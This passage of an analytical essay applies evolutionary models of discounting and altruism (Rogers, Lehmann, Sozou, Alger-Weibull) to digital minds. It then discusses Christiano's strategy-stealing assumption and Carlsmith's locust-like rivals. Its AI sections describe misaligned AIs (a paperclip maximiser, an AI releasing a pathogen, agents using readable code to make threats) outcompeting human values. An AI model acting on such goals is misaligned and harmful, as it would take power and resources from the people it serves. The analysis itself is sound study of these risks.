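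However, other people's descendants can use the cure too. In a village of 10,000 people that nobody enters or leaves, a villager would have $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ descendants after 14 generations, or about 350 years, if family lines stayed separate. That is more than the whole village, so the lines must overlap, and before long nearly everyone descends from both the discoverer and most of the discoverer's neighbours. If the cure gives every villager 1 per cent more offspring, genes with a share $p$ of the population have a share of $1.01p/1.01 = p$ afterwards. The cure therefore doesn't make the discoverer's genes more common, and whatever the discoverer gave up to find it has made them rarer.

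So selection can favour caring about a lineage's distant descendants as much as its near ones, but not once that lineage has merged with everyone else's. The exception is a village that competes with other villages, where selection can still favour this concern after the lineages within it have merged.

### Where a rate of 2 per cent comes from

Ronald Fisher noticed that population growth works like an interest rate. In a growing population, a child born now makes up a larger share of its generation than a child born later, so selection favours having children early. But in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, Collins quotes Fisher's observation that populations grow much more slowly than money earns interest. Something besides population growth must therefore make people impatient.

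The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, proposed that people discount the future because inheritance is imperfect. He assumed that human preferences had reached an evolutionary equilibrium, where no mutation that changed them could spread. Suppose a mother gives up a little consumption and invests it at interest rate $i$. One generation later, after time $T$, her daughter receives the proceeds, when she is as old and as rich as her mother was when she invested.

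Since the two are alike at that age, a given amount of consumption does as much for the daughter's survival and future births as it would have done for the mother's. The investment has grown by a factor of $e^{iT}$. But the daughter has only a one in two chance of carrying any particular gene of her mother's. If the population grows at rate $\rho$, each birth has also become a smaller part of the whole, by a factor of $e^{-\rho T}$. A gene for making the investment neither gains nor loses when

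$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-\rho T}\,e^{iT} = 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad i = \frac{\ln 2}{T} + \rho.$$

Rogers set $T$ at 28.9 years, based on 1906 records from Taiwan, and assumed that growth had been close to zero for most of human history. The formula then gives 2.4 per cent a year, which he considered close to actual long-term interest rates. At that rate, a one-dollar benefit 300 years from now is worth less than a tenth of a cent today.

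He also calculated how discounting should vary with age, using birth and death records from several populations. A woman of 20 should value a benefit that arrives when she is 40 about 53 per cent as much as the same benefit now. Young adults should discount short delays most steeply, because their capacity to have children is about to decline. For delays of more than 50 years, the calculated rate is near 2 per cent at every age. Higher mortality hardly changes these results, since a population of constant size with more deaths must also have more births.

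Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accepted the general approach but rejected Rogers's figure for the interest rate. A woman who has a daughter at 20 would have to invest for 20 years to help her when she reaches that age, while a woman who has one at 30 would have to invest for 30. In a population of constant size, Rogers's reasoning implies a return of 3.5 per cent in the first family and 2.3 per cent in the second. One market interest rate can't satisfy both. At 2.3 per cent the younger mother should invest nothing for this purpose, so the rate can't be inferred from her behaviour.

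Robson and Szentes constructed an example in which parents save for their children, but the children use the savings at a younger age than their parents were when they saved. The return needed for selection to favour saving then depends on how much extra food improves survival at each age, as well as on relatedness. Rogers had also measured children's reproductive prospects as if all children were alike, although those who inherit more have better prospects. In the example, his method leads to less saving than selection would favour. He also left out the risk that a child dies before receiving anything.

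The predictions about age are also uncertain. Using a later model, *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) likewise found that the young may be too impatient and the old too patient. But *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates probably follow a U shape over a lifetime, whereas Rogers predicts that they are low in childhood and highest in early adulthood.

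Rogers still identifies a real cause of impatience, because each child carries only half of a parent's genes. But the argument doesn't establish that evolution should produce a rate of 2 per cent, or any other rate.

### Risks that strike everyone at once

People often appear much more impatient than Rogers's formula suggests. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, cite estimated discount rates of 12 to 20 per cent a year. They begin with a simple case in which each individual faces separate risks. Someone who delays having a child for a year may die before having it, and the rest of the population grows while they wait. Selection therefore favours a discount rate equal to the death rate plus the population growth rate. Among modern hunter-gatherers, annual mortality rises from about 1 per cent at age ten to 4 per cent at sixty. With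 no long-run population growth, the discount rate in this simple case would be far below 12 per cent.

The proposed explanation is that droughts, epidemics and famines kill many people at once. Suppose that in normal years 2 per cent of a population dies, and the population still grows by 2 per cent. About once a century, a disaster kills about 86 per cent of people, regardless of age, which keeps long-run growth at zero. The average death rate over good and bad years is then about 2.9 per cent a year, so the simple rule predicts a discount rate of the same size.

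A disaster that cuts every family's numbers by the same proportion leaves their shares of the population unchanged. Families gain or lose share only between such disasters, when someone who delays a birth by a year falls 4 per cent behind. Selection therefore favours a discount rate of 4 per cent.

This narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it. Modern hunter-gatherer groups often grow by a little over 2 per cent a year. If ancestral groups did the same between crashes, adding normal mortality gives a rate of about 3 to 6 per cent, still well below 12 per cent.

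The same mathematics implies that selection does not make people take account of the risk of extinction, which is discouraging for anyone worried about catastrophes. Collins's *Impatience and aggregate risk* describes an extreme case, a population that each year either doubles or dies out. If everyone dies, it makes no difference how patient anyone was, so selection adjusts people only to the years in which the population doubles. They therefore discount as if it were certain to double every year.

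Selection within such a population also would not favour people who make extinction less likely. A family that spent a tenth of its income on preventing the disaster would save its rivals as well as itself, and would have less to spend on its own children. If there were many separate populations, those with more such families would die out less often, but this is selection between groups, which has the limits described earlier. Longtermists today often care most about risks that threaten everyone, which are the risks that selection within a population least favours reducing.

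### Improving a place that descendants inherit

Some animals' work benefits later generations living in the same place. A beaver's dam may outlast the beaver, and generations of prairie dogs use the same burrows. In *The evolution of trans-generational altruism*, Lehmann (2007) asked when selection would favour such work if it lowered the builder's reproduction.

His model uses the same arrangement of islands as Taylor's result, in which helping one's neighbours doesn't pay because the neighbours' extra young compete with the helper's own. Each island has $N$ breeders, and a share $m$ of the young leave. An act costs its performer $C$ offspring and gives a total of $B_t$ extra offspring to whoever lives on the island $t$ generations later. Selection favours the act when

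$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{B_t\,(1-m)^t}{N} > C.$$

For $t = 0$, this is Taylor's condition, where helpers count only their own share of the benefit. Later generations differ because they don't compete with the helper. In each generation, a line of descent stays on the island with probability $1-m$, so benefits $t$ generations ahead have weight $(1-m)^t$.

On a hypothetical island with ten breeders, an individual that builds a nest has one fewer offspring. The nest gives the island's residents five extra offspring in total in the builder's generation, and loses a tenth of its usefulness in each later generation. Without the later benefits, the builder's share would be 0.5 offspring, too little to make up for the one lost. The table shows the total return to the builder when the later benefits are included, and the overall strength of selection for building.

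| Share of young that leave | Return on a cost of 1 | Strength of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 1.14 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.9 | −0.09 |

When half of the young leave the island, strangers get too much of the benefit and selection works against building. When hardly any leave, the return on building is highest, but selection is weak because nearly everyone on the island is already related, so builders and non-builders differ little. On a completely isolated island, the benefits don't affect selection, because everyone there gains equally and nobody carries the trait elsewhere.

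Lehmann's weights fall much more slowly than relatedness does down a single family line. If 10 per cent of the young leave, a benefit 20 generations ahead keeps 12 per cent of its weight, whereas a single descendant 20 generations on has a relatedness of about one in a million. This is because the nest serves all the builder's descendants who stay, and their number grows as the relatedness of each one falls. With generations of 25 years, this weight falls by only about 0.4 per cent a year.

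The same reasoning applies when an animal damages its surroundings. By stripping them, it may have more young now at the expense of those who live there later. Selection can favour restraint if its own relatives will be the ones harmed, and does so most strongly in lineages that stay in one place. Lehmann suggests that farming increased humans' effects on later generations, since people began to leave them houses, fields and granaries.

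This is the best evidence from biology that selection can favour real sacrifices for individuals who don't yet exist. But selection favours them only because the place passes mostly to the builder's kin, and because some of those kin then spread to other islands at the expense of the residents there.

### Private and communal discount rates

*Individual and social discounting in a viscous population* (Sozou, 2009) used a similar model to compare how an organism should discount benefits to itself and to its community. In a viscous population, members don't move far from home. Individuals die at a rate of $k$ a year, and disasters destroy whole communities at a rate of $\omega$. A share $v$ of the young settle elsewhere.

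A benefit to oneself is worthless after one's death, so the private discount rate is the total risk of dying, $\omega + k$. A benefit to the community keeps some of its value, because relatives may still live there. Each time a resident dies, an outsider takes the place with probability $v$, so relatedness to the community falls at a rate of $kv$. The two rates are

$$\text{private} = \omega + k, \qquad \text{social} = \omega + kv.$$

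Suppose that 2 per cent of individuals die each year, disasters destroy one community in a thousand each year, and 10 per cent of the young settle elsewhere. The private rate is then 2.1 per cent and the social rate 0.3 per cent. Concern for others can still be weak at the start, even with a low social rate. In a community of ten, an immediate benefit to a randomly chosen member counts for a tenth as much as the same benefit to oneself, solely because one has a one-in-ten chance of being chosen. The table shows how the values change with delay, relative to an immediate benefit to oneself.

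| Delay in years | Benefit to oneself | Benefit to a random member of the community |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.074 |
| 128 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 300 | 0.002 | 0.041 |

After about 128 years, the community matters more. Sozou also found that if a community compels all its members to contribute, selection favours more spending on shared projects, but the discount rate on their future benefits stays the same.

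Robson and Szentes (2014), in *A biological theory of social discounting*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. They assumed that selection among individuals shapes private saving, while selection among groups shapes what groups save together. Private investments then have to return at least 2 to 3 percentage points more than public ones, so people are more patient when they act together than when they act alone. The result depends on groups competing strongly enough for group selection to work.

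Both models support something like Christiano's claim, but only for communities that compete with others. Sozou points out that without competition between planets, selection can't directly favour behaviour that benefits the whole planet, so it gives no basis for any discount rate on humanity's welfare. He suggests people care about problems such as climate change because their ancestors' concern for the future affected only their own neighbourhoods, where it mostly helped kin.

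If he is right, concern for all future people is a by-product of selection for something narrower. It could still last a long time, since it may reduce its holders' fitness only slightly, but these models give no reason to expect selection to strengthen it.

### Agents that do not age and can copy themselves

These models were not designed for digital minds or organisations that could last indefinitely, so applying them to such agents is an inference. But the formulas do show which causes of impatience would disappear for them.

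Rogers noted that if offspring are genetically identical to their parents, relatedness is 1 instead of 1/2, so the $\ln 2$ disappears from his formula and only population growth remains. This is why the economists Hansson and Stuart, who had assumed identical offspring, found that selection should make the interest rate equal to the rate of population growth. For human values, the formula would give a higher rate. It would rise from 2.4 to 5.6 per cent a year if 1/2 were replaced by the correlation of about 0.2 between German parents' and children's patience.

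Exact copying would promote patience only if values also stayed the same over time. Suppose each new copy of a digital mind has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's values. Copying once a year then adds about 1 percentage point to the mind's annual discount rate. If it is copied every day, each time from the previous day's copy, the chance that the original values last a year is less than 3 per cent, and selection would only weakly favour planning beyond a few months. Selection would therefore favour patience in minds that are copied often only if the copying preserved their values with extremely high fidelity.

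Population growth would matter more for digital minds than it has for humans. If their numbers doubled every two weeks, as Hanson thinks the economy might, a copy made a year from now would be a share of the population about 70 million times smaller than a copy made today. Selection would then favour copying now over almost anything that brought benefits later, except investments that also doubled every two weeks. The discount rate could approach zero only after growth had slowed.

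The individuals in Sozou's model don't age, but they still discount at 2.1 per cent in the example above because they die from other causes. For a digital mind, the relevant risk would be losing every copy, or losing the property on which the copies depend. If the chance of this were one in a thousand each year and nothing else caused discounting, a benefit 300 years away would keep 74 per cent of its value.

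Secure ownership would have an effect similar to low dispersal. An agent that kept its land or computers and left them to exact copies of itself would lose nothing to newcomers, so it could gain from improvements that took centuries to produce benefits. But as on the isolated island, patience would not spread if the agent never used its gains to expand elsewhere, because the agent would keep its share of the world without increasing it.

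The predicted discount rate could fall close to zero for agents that copy themselves faithfully, rarely lose anything and live in a population that has stopped growing. Such an agent would care as much about its copies' share of the population in ten thousand years as about their share today, but nothing in the models implies that it would care about anyone else's share.

Selection would also be very weak by then. In a population of constant size where hardly anyone dies and property rarely changes hands, hardly anyone can multiply, so the balance between patient and impatient agents barely changes. Selection could take an extremely long time to remove the remaining impatience. Agents would mostly keep whatever attitude to the future they had when growth ended, unless they redesigned themselves or kept trading and investing in ways that moved wealth towards the patient.

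## Whether altruists can compete on equal terms

Biological models of patience describe creatures that act on inherited preferences. But a capable planner can work out how to outcompete others and do so, whatever its ultimate goals. If altruists can do this as well as anyone else, selection cannot favour their rivals, and altruism might survive without the special conditions that Hamilton's rule requires.

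### Copying a rival's strategy

The two people in Christiano's 2013 argument have different plans for the universe but would begin in the same way. So would a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible and a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The utilitarian can build the same factories and weapons as the AI, make the same alliances and save at the same rate. Their behaviour differs only at the end, when the utilitarian uses its resources to create happy minds and the AI uses them to make paperclips.

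Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, stated this idea in general form. He supposed that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent strategy that gains about as much influence. The influence must be flexible, meaning its owner can decide later how to use it.

The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts its owner. So if the second player had a sure way to win, the first could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both would then win, which is impossible. Similarly, when two equal sides divide a fixed prize, neither can have a strategy that guarantees more than half, because the other side could use it too. This reasoning fails if one side starts with more, if some moves are open to only one side, or if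 the size of the prize depends on how they compete.

Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, not as an established fact. In the discussion below his post, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes about what they want and cannot copy strategies they don't understand. An AI that respected its owners' mistakes could lose to one with no such owners. Christiano replied that the owners could ask for flexible influence and continued control over it. Their AI would then use everything that rival AIs knew to judge which resources mattered.

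He was more worried that some people wouldn't try, and would hand their resources to a badly designed AI because that seemed sensible at the time. People who care less about the long term than their AI rivals do would also start with less influence over the long-term future. Christiano considered this a one-time loss, but Dai thought the loss could still be a large part of the future's potential value.

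In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished the assumption that altruists can compete on equal terms from the worry that AI will do nearly all work better than biological humans. He expects AI to do so, but it could still do that work guided by humane values, just as a parent can hire a guard to protect the children without being good at guarding.

It may also be harder to make an AI pursue good goals than bad ones. For example, a developer can count clicks more easily than improvements in people's lives. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* sorts the eleven problems Christiano listed, several of which are of this kind. It is easier to build AIs and institutions for goals that are easy to check, for instance, and easier to coordinate around simple goals. Carlsmith asks whether altruists would still be at a disadvantage if all these difficulties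 disappeared.

### Losses that everyone would prefer to avoid

Competition can leave all parties worse off without favouring any of their values. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, an online exchange that Dai began, includes a simple model. Two powers each own half of a galaxy and race to settle a second one. They divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they spend on the race, so if one spends $a$ and the other $b$, the first ends up with

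$$(0.5-a)+\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If one power spends 0.25, the other does best by spending 0.25 too. Each then has a quarter of the old galaxy and half of the new one, or 0.75 in total. If they had agreed to split the new galaxy without a race, each would have had 1.

A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would both gain from such an agreement. Carlsmith is optimistic that parties will avoid many losses of this kind, because nobody wants them and better technology may make promises more credible. He thinks Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't distinguish these losses clearly enough from cases where good values lose.

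The size of these losses is disputed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that a power could send enormous numbers of probes at nearly the speed of light using a tiny fraction of its resources, so using more would gain it little. Raising a probe's speed from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy. The faster probe would reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, about 23,000 years sooner. That could decide who gets there first, but if each probe needs little enough energy, even several such increases in energy would use only a small part of a galaxy's resources. Dai answered that competitors could use the remaining resources for more colony ships and armed escorts, which have no natural limit like the speed of light.

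Dai also argues that altruists can lose out even when everyone avoids disaster. In his example, at most one of two competitors, A and B, can win. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2, while B values its own at 3 and A's at 0. Both value a disaster, in which neither wins, at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise causes the disaster. If A passes, B has the same options, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

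If B gets its turn, it will press the button, because a 60 per cent chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and passing is worth 1.5. A can foresee this. A has the same button, and pressing it is worth 1.8 to A as well. Passing is worth 1.2 to A (a 60 per cent chance of B's victory), and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Nobody takes any risk, and no other outcome would be better for both, but B gets everything it wanted because it was more willing to risk disaster.

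This shows that smooth negotiation doesn't guarantee equal shares. But A surrenders only because it likes B's victory almost as much as its own. If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, it would press. A utilitarian who thinks a universe of paperclips is worthless would not give in. The altruists most vulnerable to this kind of threat are those whose rivals would create a tolerable future, so they also have less to lose. Greenblatt thinks that once people can reliably align AI, longtermists will mostly be dividing a nearly fixed prize. In that case, threats to destroy it would be serious but unusual.

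### When good values are the handicap

Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival with locust-like values, which seeks only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning most of one galaxy let either side reach the next 1 per cent faster, a paperclip maximiser would agree that neither should do it, because it wants the matter for paperclips. A locust-like rival would refuse, because it values burning resources to expand. It would also enjoy an arms race that everyone else wanted to avoid.

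We can add such a rival to the two-galaxy model. It spends everything it owns on each race, while the altruist spends the amount that leaves it with the most after the next race. The old galaxy is again worth 1, and each side starts with half of it.

| Race for | Locust-like power's share of the new galaxy | Altruist's total holdings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Second galaxy | 71% | 0.59 |
| Third galaxy | 84% | 0.61 |
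| Fourth galaxy | 92% | 0.62 |

The altruist keeps most of what it has but wins a smaller and smaller share of each new galaxy. It could win half of each by spending everything too, but then it would have nothing left for the happy lives it wanted to create. It keeps its holdings only because, in the model, the other side can't attack them.

Carlsmith concedes that the example is a little artificial, because he took something that other agents would agree to avoid and imagined a rival that wants it for its own sake. Competition might never produce such a rival, but less extreme versions are more plausible. As Christiano observed, organisations that value growth for its own sake grow more easily than those that pursue it for a cause. Carlsmith likewise expects pressure towards valuing power for its own sake, even if nobody becomes a pure locust.

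He lists several other possible handicaps, including moral constraints. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer options than a rival willing to do so, although its honesty may also attract partners, as with Hendrycks's law-abiding AI.

In other cases the winning strategy does harm, even though no rule forbids it. Perhaps the most productive economy relies on miserable workers, or the strongest state is a tyranny. Suppose copying a cruel rival would raise an altruist's share of the future from 40 to 50 per cent, but the resulting suffering would cancel a quarter of the larger share's value. That share would then be worth the equivalent of 37.5 per cent, so the altruist should accept the smaller one. Carlsmith doesn't think the recent success of liberal societies rules out such cases, because a century of evidence covers very few of the political systems that might exist.

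Altruists may also have to protect dependants such as biological humans, who need food and air and can catch diseases. An AI that doesn't care about humans could release a pathogen at no risk to itself. Greenblatt mentions that people might have to live in sealed bunkers and limit the ideas they are exposed to. This disadvantage should shrink with time, since protecting ten billion people would take a large share of Earth's resources but a negligible share of a galaxy's.

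Preventing value drift also takes resources. If one lineage checks every new generation of minds for changes in their values, and this lowers its growth by half a percentage point a year, its share falls from 50 to about 18 per cent after 300 years. But the faster lineage doesn't preserve its original values, so its members may want something quite different by then, and some of them might be altruists. A lineage that ignores drift can therefore outgrow careful altruists without any particular rival value becoming permanently dominant.

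Some values may also be easier to argue for than others. It isn't clear that this hurts altruists, since many people find concern for others appealing. But a persuasive AI could make almost any view more attractive.

Finally, altruists may spend time thinking about what is good while less careful rivals act. Suppose a rival launches its ships at 99 per cent of light speed, and the altruist reflects for 1,000 years before launching at 99.9 per cent. The altruist overtakes the rival after about 110,000 light-years, so it might lose much of the Milky Way but would still reach Andromeda first. If both sides' ships travel at the same speed, the altruist never catches up. Altruists can therefore reflect for a long time without losing much only if technology is still improving, or if the parties have already agreed who will own what.

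An audience member pointed out that many of these handicaps could affect bad values too. A cruel religion may have strict taboos, for example, and a dictator may have frail heirs to protect. Carlsmith agreed but replied that altruists compete against every value system that appears, so a single one without these handicaps might defeat them. He also doubted that all competitors fit on one scale of strength, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Without a single strongest strategy, competition might sustain several value systems instead of eliminating all but one.

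### Restraining the competitors

Agreements can't stop an agent that values competition for its own sake, so Carlsmith thinks someone would have to stop such agents from arising or becoming powerful. A society could forbid anyone to create them. It could also limit space settlement, reproduction, technical progress or military power.

Carlsmith finds these remedies frightening. He compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Authorities with the power to suppress dangerous values could also suppress harmless ones, and might end learning and experiment. They would also have to prevent selection inside their own institutions, since departments and officials compete too. Carlsmith observes that people who argue for such control tend to imagine the best version of it but might get a much worse one.

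Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how bad a world of locust-like agents would be. Carlsmith thinks it might be better than the name suggests. Its inhabitants would have to be highly intelligent to build spacecraft and outwit each other. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. They might also have many different strategies, much as nature has many different species. He is less hopeful about kindness to the weak, and suggests that people might feel about such a world as they do about nature, which contains much suffering.

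He concludes that the assumption may well fail in important ways, and that the best futures probably require considerable restraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are involved. This is a judgement about how to trade off the risk of locust-like agents against the risk of abuses of control, since nobody can yet estimate how likely either is.

### Whether defence beats attack in space

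Locust-like rivals would do much less damage if altruists could hold on to their resources. If two civilisations each commanded a whole galaxy's energy and were as far apart as the Milky Way and Andromeda, known physics suggests that a well-prepared defender would have the advantage.

The attacker could combine the output of many stars into a beam. A beam of $10^{35}$ watts would deliver enough energy to break up the Earth in about two thousandths of a second, and would arrive without warning. But the attacker would be aiming by light that left its target 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a space habitat had changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of those 5 million years, it could be about 1,000 times as far from its expected position as the Earth is from the Sun.

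Missiles could steer towards a moving target, but at 90 per cent of light speed they would arrive almost 280,000 years after the light from their launch, and the defender would only have to push them slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down, which would make it easy to see. It would then have to fight an established civilisation without supplies from home.

These advantages depend on spreading out. A civilisation that has built most of its machinery around stars would be easy to hit, because an attacker could predict the stars' positions. Moving everything into scattered habitats wastes some energy, so staying safe takes resources even if attacking takes more. Distance also gives little protection within a single solar system, where weapons could arrive in minutes or months.

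Unknown physics could change the answer. Greenblatt mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a region of space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads at close to the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. If anyone could trigger this, a small group could threaten all its neighbours, however well defended they were.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage, and that ignoring locust-like agents would therefore lose roughly 20 per cent of the future's value. That estimate of the loss seems low if such agents are better at reaching new territory first, because strong defences would then protect their gains too.

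### When a visible conscience pays

So far altruists have at best matched their rivals, but good motives can also be an advantage if others can see them. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) gives the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but someone who is known to blush is easier to trust. Similarly, a conscience makes people unwilling to cheat even when they would gain from it, so others can believe their promises.

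Suppose two business partners earn 3 each if both are honest and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the honest partner earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each partner earns more by cheating whatever the other does. But if everyone can recognise honesty, honest people choose each other and earn 3 each, while cheats are left with each other and earn 1 each.

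Now suppose that some cheats can fake honesty. A cheat who passes as honest with probability $m$ earns about $5m+(1-m)=1+4m$ on average, as long as cheats are rare. Honesty then pays only if

$$1+4m<3,$$

which means that people must detect more than half of the cheats. Numbers matter too. If a quarter of cheats can pass as honest, honest people do better only when they make up more than a fifth of the population. Below that, too many of the people who seem honest are cheats. A visible conscience can therefore protect an honest majority and still fail to spread from a very small start, much like reciprocity.

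This advantage disappears if motives are completely hidden. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) describes earlier research on populations in which people meet at random and preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. In these populations, evolution usually favours something other than pure self-interest when people know each other's preferences, but it leads to pure self-interest when they don't (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001; Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007). Hidden motives affect a person's payoff only through what he or she does, so any motive that leads to a less profitable action is a disadvantage. Everyone in the partnership would therefore end up cheating.

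A visible temper or taste for revenge can benefit its owner, just as a visible conscience can. Suppose one person proposes how to divide £10 and another can either accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. A responder known to reject anything below £4 will be offered £4, while one known to accept anything may be offered £1. In Dai's game, A surrendered because it knew that B didn't care about A's victory. If A had believed that B valued A's victory at 2, A would have passed, and B would have had only a 60 per cent chance of winning.

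People's motives can also become easier or harder to detect. Cheats benefit from better disguises, and honest people benefit from signals that are harder to fake, so the current balance between them may not last.

### Homo moralis

In Alger and Weibull's model, moral motives can survive even when nobody can see them, because people meet others like themselves more often than chance would suggest. They do so because they share relatives, a neighbourhood, a religion or a culture.

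They call the type of person that evolution then favours *Homo moralis*. Write $\pi(x,y)$ for the material payoff from doing $x$ when the other person does $y$. *Homo moralis* chooses $x$ to maximise

$$(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y)+\kappa\,\pi(x,x).$$

The first term is self-interest. The second is the payoff if the other person did the same thing, which resembles Kant's rule to act only as one could want everyone to act. The moral weight $\kappa$ runs from 0 for a purely selfish person to 1 for someone who considers only what would happen if everyone did the same.

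In the partnership example, being honest with an honest partner is worth 3, and cheating that partner is worth $5(1-\kappa)+\kappa=5-4\kappa$. Honesty is at least as good when $\kappa$ is one half or more, so mutual honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither partner can do better by changing behaviour alone.

This assumes that people must either always be honest or always cheat. If they can also cheat some of the time, the moral weight has to reach two-thirds before they are always honest. At a weight of one half, cheating 10 per cent of the time raises a person's payoff against an honest partner from 3 to 3.2. If both partners did it, each would get 2.89. The average of 3.2 and 2.89 is slightly over 3, so even a fairly moral person would cheat occasionally. The table shows behaviour in an equilibrium where both partners have the same weight and act alike.

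| Moral weight | How often each is honest | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0% | 1 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 1.69 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 2.56 |
| 2/3 or more | 100% | 3 |

Alger and Weibull proved that the moral weight $\kappa$ that evolution favours equals the index of assortativity, $\sigma$, which is how much more likely a person is to meet someone of a given type if they are of that type themselves. It plays much the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's rule. If a few habitual cheaters appear in an honest population, they meet one another with probability $\sigma$ and honest people otherwise, so their average payoff is $5(1-\sigma)+\sigma$. *Homo moralis* considers the same sum when deciding whether to cheat, with $\kappa$ in place of $\sigma$. If the two are equal, no rare newcomer can improve on its behaviour.

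Selection works against pure selfishness whenever people are at all likely to meet their own type and their actions affect each other's payoffs. Alger and Weibull add that *Homo moralis* behaves roughly as people do in laboratory experiments, where they share money with strangers and contribute more to common projects than purely selfish people would. This is only modest support, since many theories fit those results.

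The theory offers altruists limited support. If people meet at random, $\sigma$ is zero and selection favours selfishness. *Homo moralis* also doesn't value other people's welfare for its own sake. And the model covers interactions in which both parties face the same choice, whereas people alive in 2300 can't do anything for people alive now. It therefore gives a reason to expect fair dealing among contemporaries but not concern for the distant future.

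### Agents that can read each other's code

Digital minds could reveal their motives by letting others inspect their code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In the partnership game, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. If both players submit this program, each earns 3. A player who switched to any other program would be cheated and earn at most 1, so even two completely selfish players can safely cooperate in a single meeting.

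This program is fragile, because two versions that differ by one space would cheat each other. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a more flexible one. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. Two such programs always cooperate, and the chain of nested simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. A program that always cheats averages only 1.2 against Oesterheld's program, so a selfish player would rather cooperate.

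Frank argues that a conscience benefits people because it makes them trustworthy in a way that selfish people can't easily imitate. If selfish agents can prove through their code that they will keep a promise, they no longer need a conscience to be trusted. Altruists could use the same programs and would compete on equal terms, but they would lose the advantage that visible good motives had given them.

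Program equilibria can also be very unequal. For example, one program could always cooperate as long as the other cheats no more than 60 per cent of the time, while the other is written to cheat exactly that often. The first player would average 1.2 and the second 4.2. The first would still accept this if the only alternative was mutual cheating, which gives each player 1. Readable code makes threats credible as well as promises, so a ruthless agent might use it to demand most of the gains.

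Copies of one mind don't need readable code to cooperate in this way. If they meet only one another, $\sigma$ is 1, and *Homo moralis* always does what would be best if every copy did the same. But their morality, like the loyalty of Shulman's copies, need not extend to outsiders. In Alger and Weibull's model, strangers benefit only because people can't tell which type they are dealing with, whereas digital minds might recognise their own copies.

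Inspecting an agent's code may also prove less than it seems to. The agent would have to show that it was running the code it displayed and would keep running it. Even then, its motives would be hard to read if it were a neural network, because neural networks are opaque. Even perfect inspection would not help against a locust-like agent, because such an agent would gain nothing from a promise to stop expanding.

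## Evidence from living human populations

Robert Frank argued that having a conscience benefits a person because other people can see it and prefer honest partners. If something similar is true of generosity, generous people today should tend to earn more, and perhaps to have more children. Researchers can test this using large surveys of giving, income and family size.

### Whether generous people have more children

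*Generosity pays* (Eriksson, Vartanova et al., 2018) used four existing surveys and found that generous people tend to have both more children and higher incomes than selfish people. The surveys covered nearly 60,000 people in the United States and Europe (Dolan, 2018, *Study finds selfish people have fewer children and earn less money*). Two of them questioned people once, and two followed the same people for years. In the British survey, the researchers scored people's generosity in 2010 by how much they gave to charity and how much time they spent volunteering, and found that the generous people's families and incomes had grown more by 2016. Pacific Standard's *Altruists Make More Money and Have More Kids* describes a similar result for Americans over a 14-year period, where the most generous quarter had the most children and the highest incomes.

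In the two surveys that questioned people only once, the highest earners were moderately generous, perhaps because the most generous people choose jobs that help others but pay little. Beasley reports in *It (literally) pays to be generous* that when Eriksson's team asked 400 adults what they expected, 68 per cent thought selfish people earn more and only 9 per cent thought the opposite. If people copy those they believe to be successful, selfish habits could spread by imitation even while generous parents raise more children.

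Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022), in *Greed*, repeated the test on 2,367 Dutch adults after registering their predictions. They measured selfishness by asking participants whether people should help others and by having participants divide money between themselves and someone else. They also measured greed, meaning a constant desire for more. The table gives the correlation of each with number of children and household income.

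| Measure | Number of children | Household income |
|---|---|---|
| Less agreement that people should help others | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| Keeping more of the money | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Greed | −0.19 | 0.07 |

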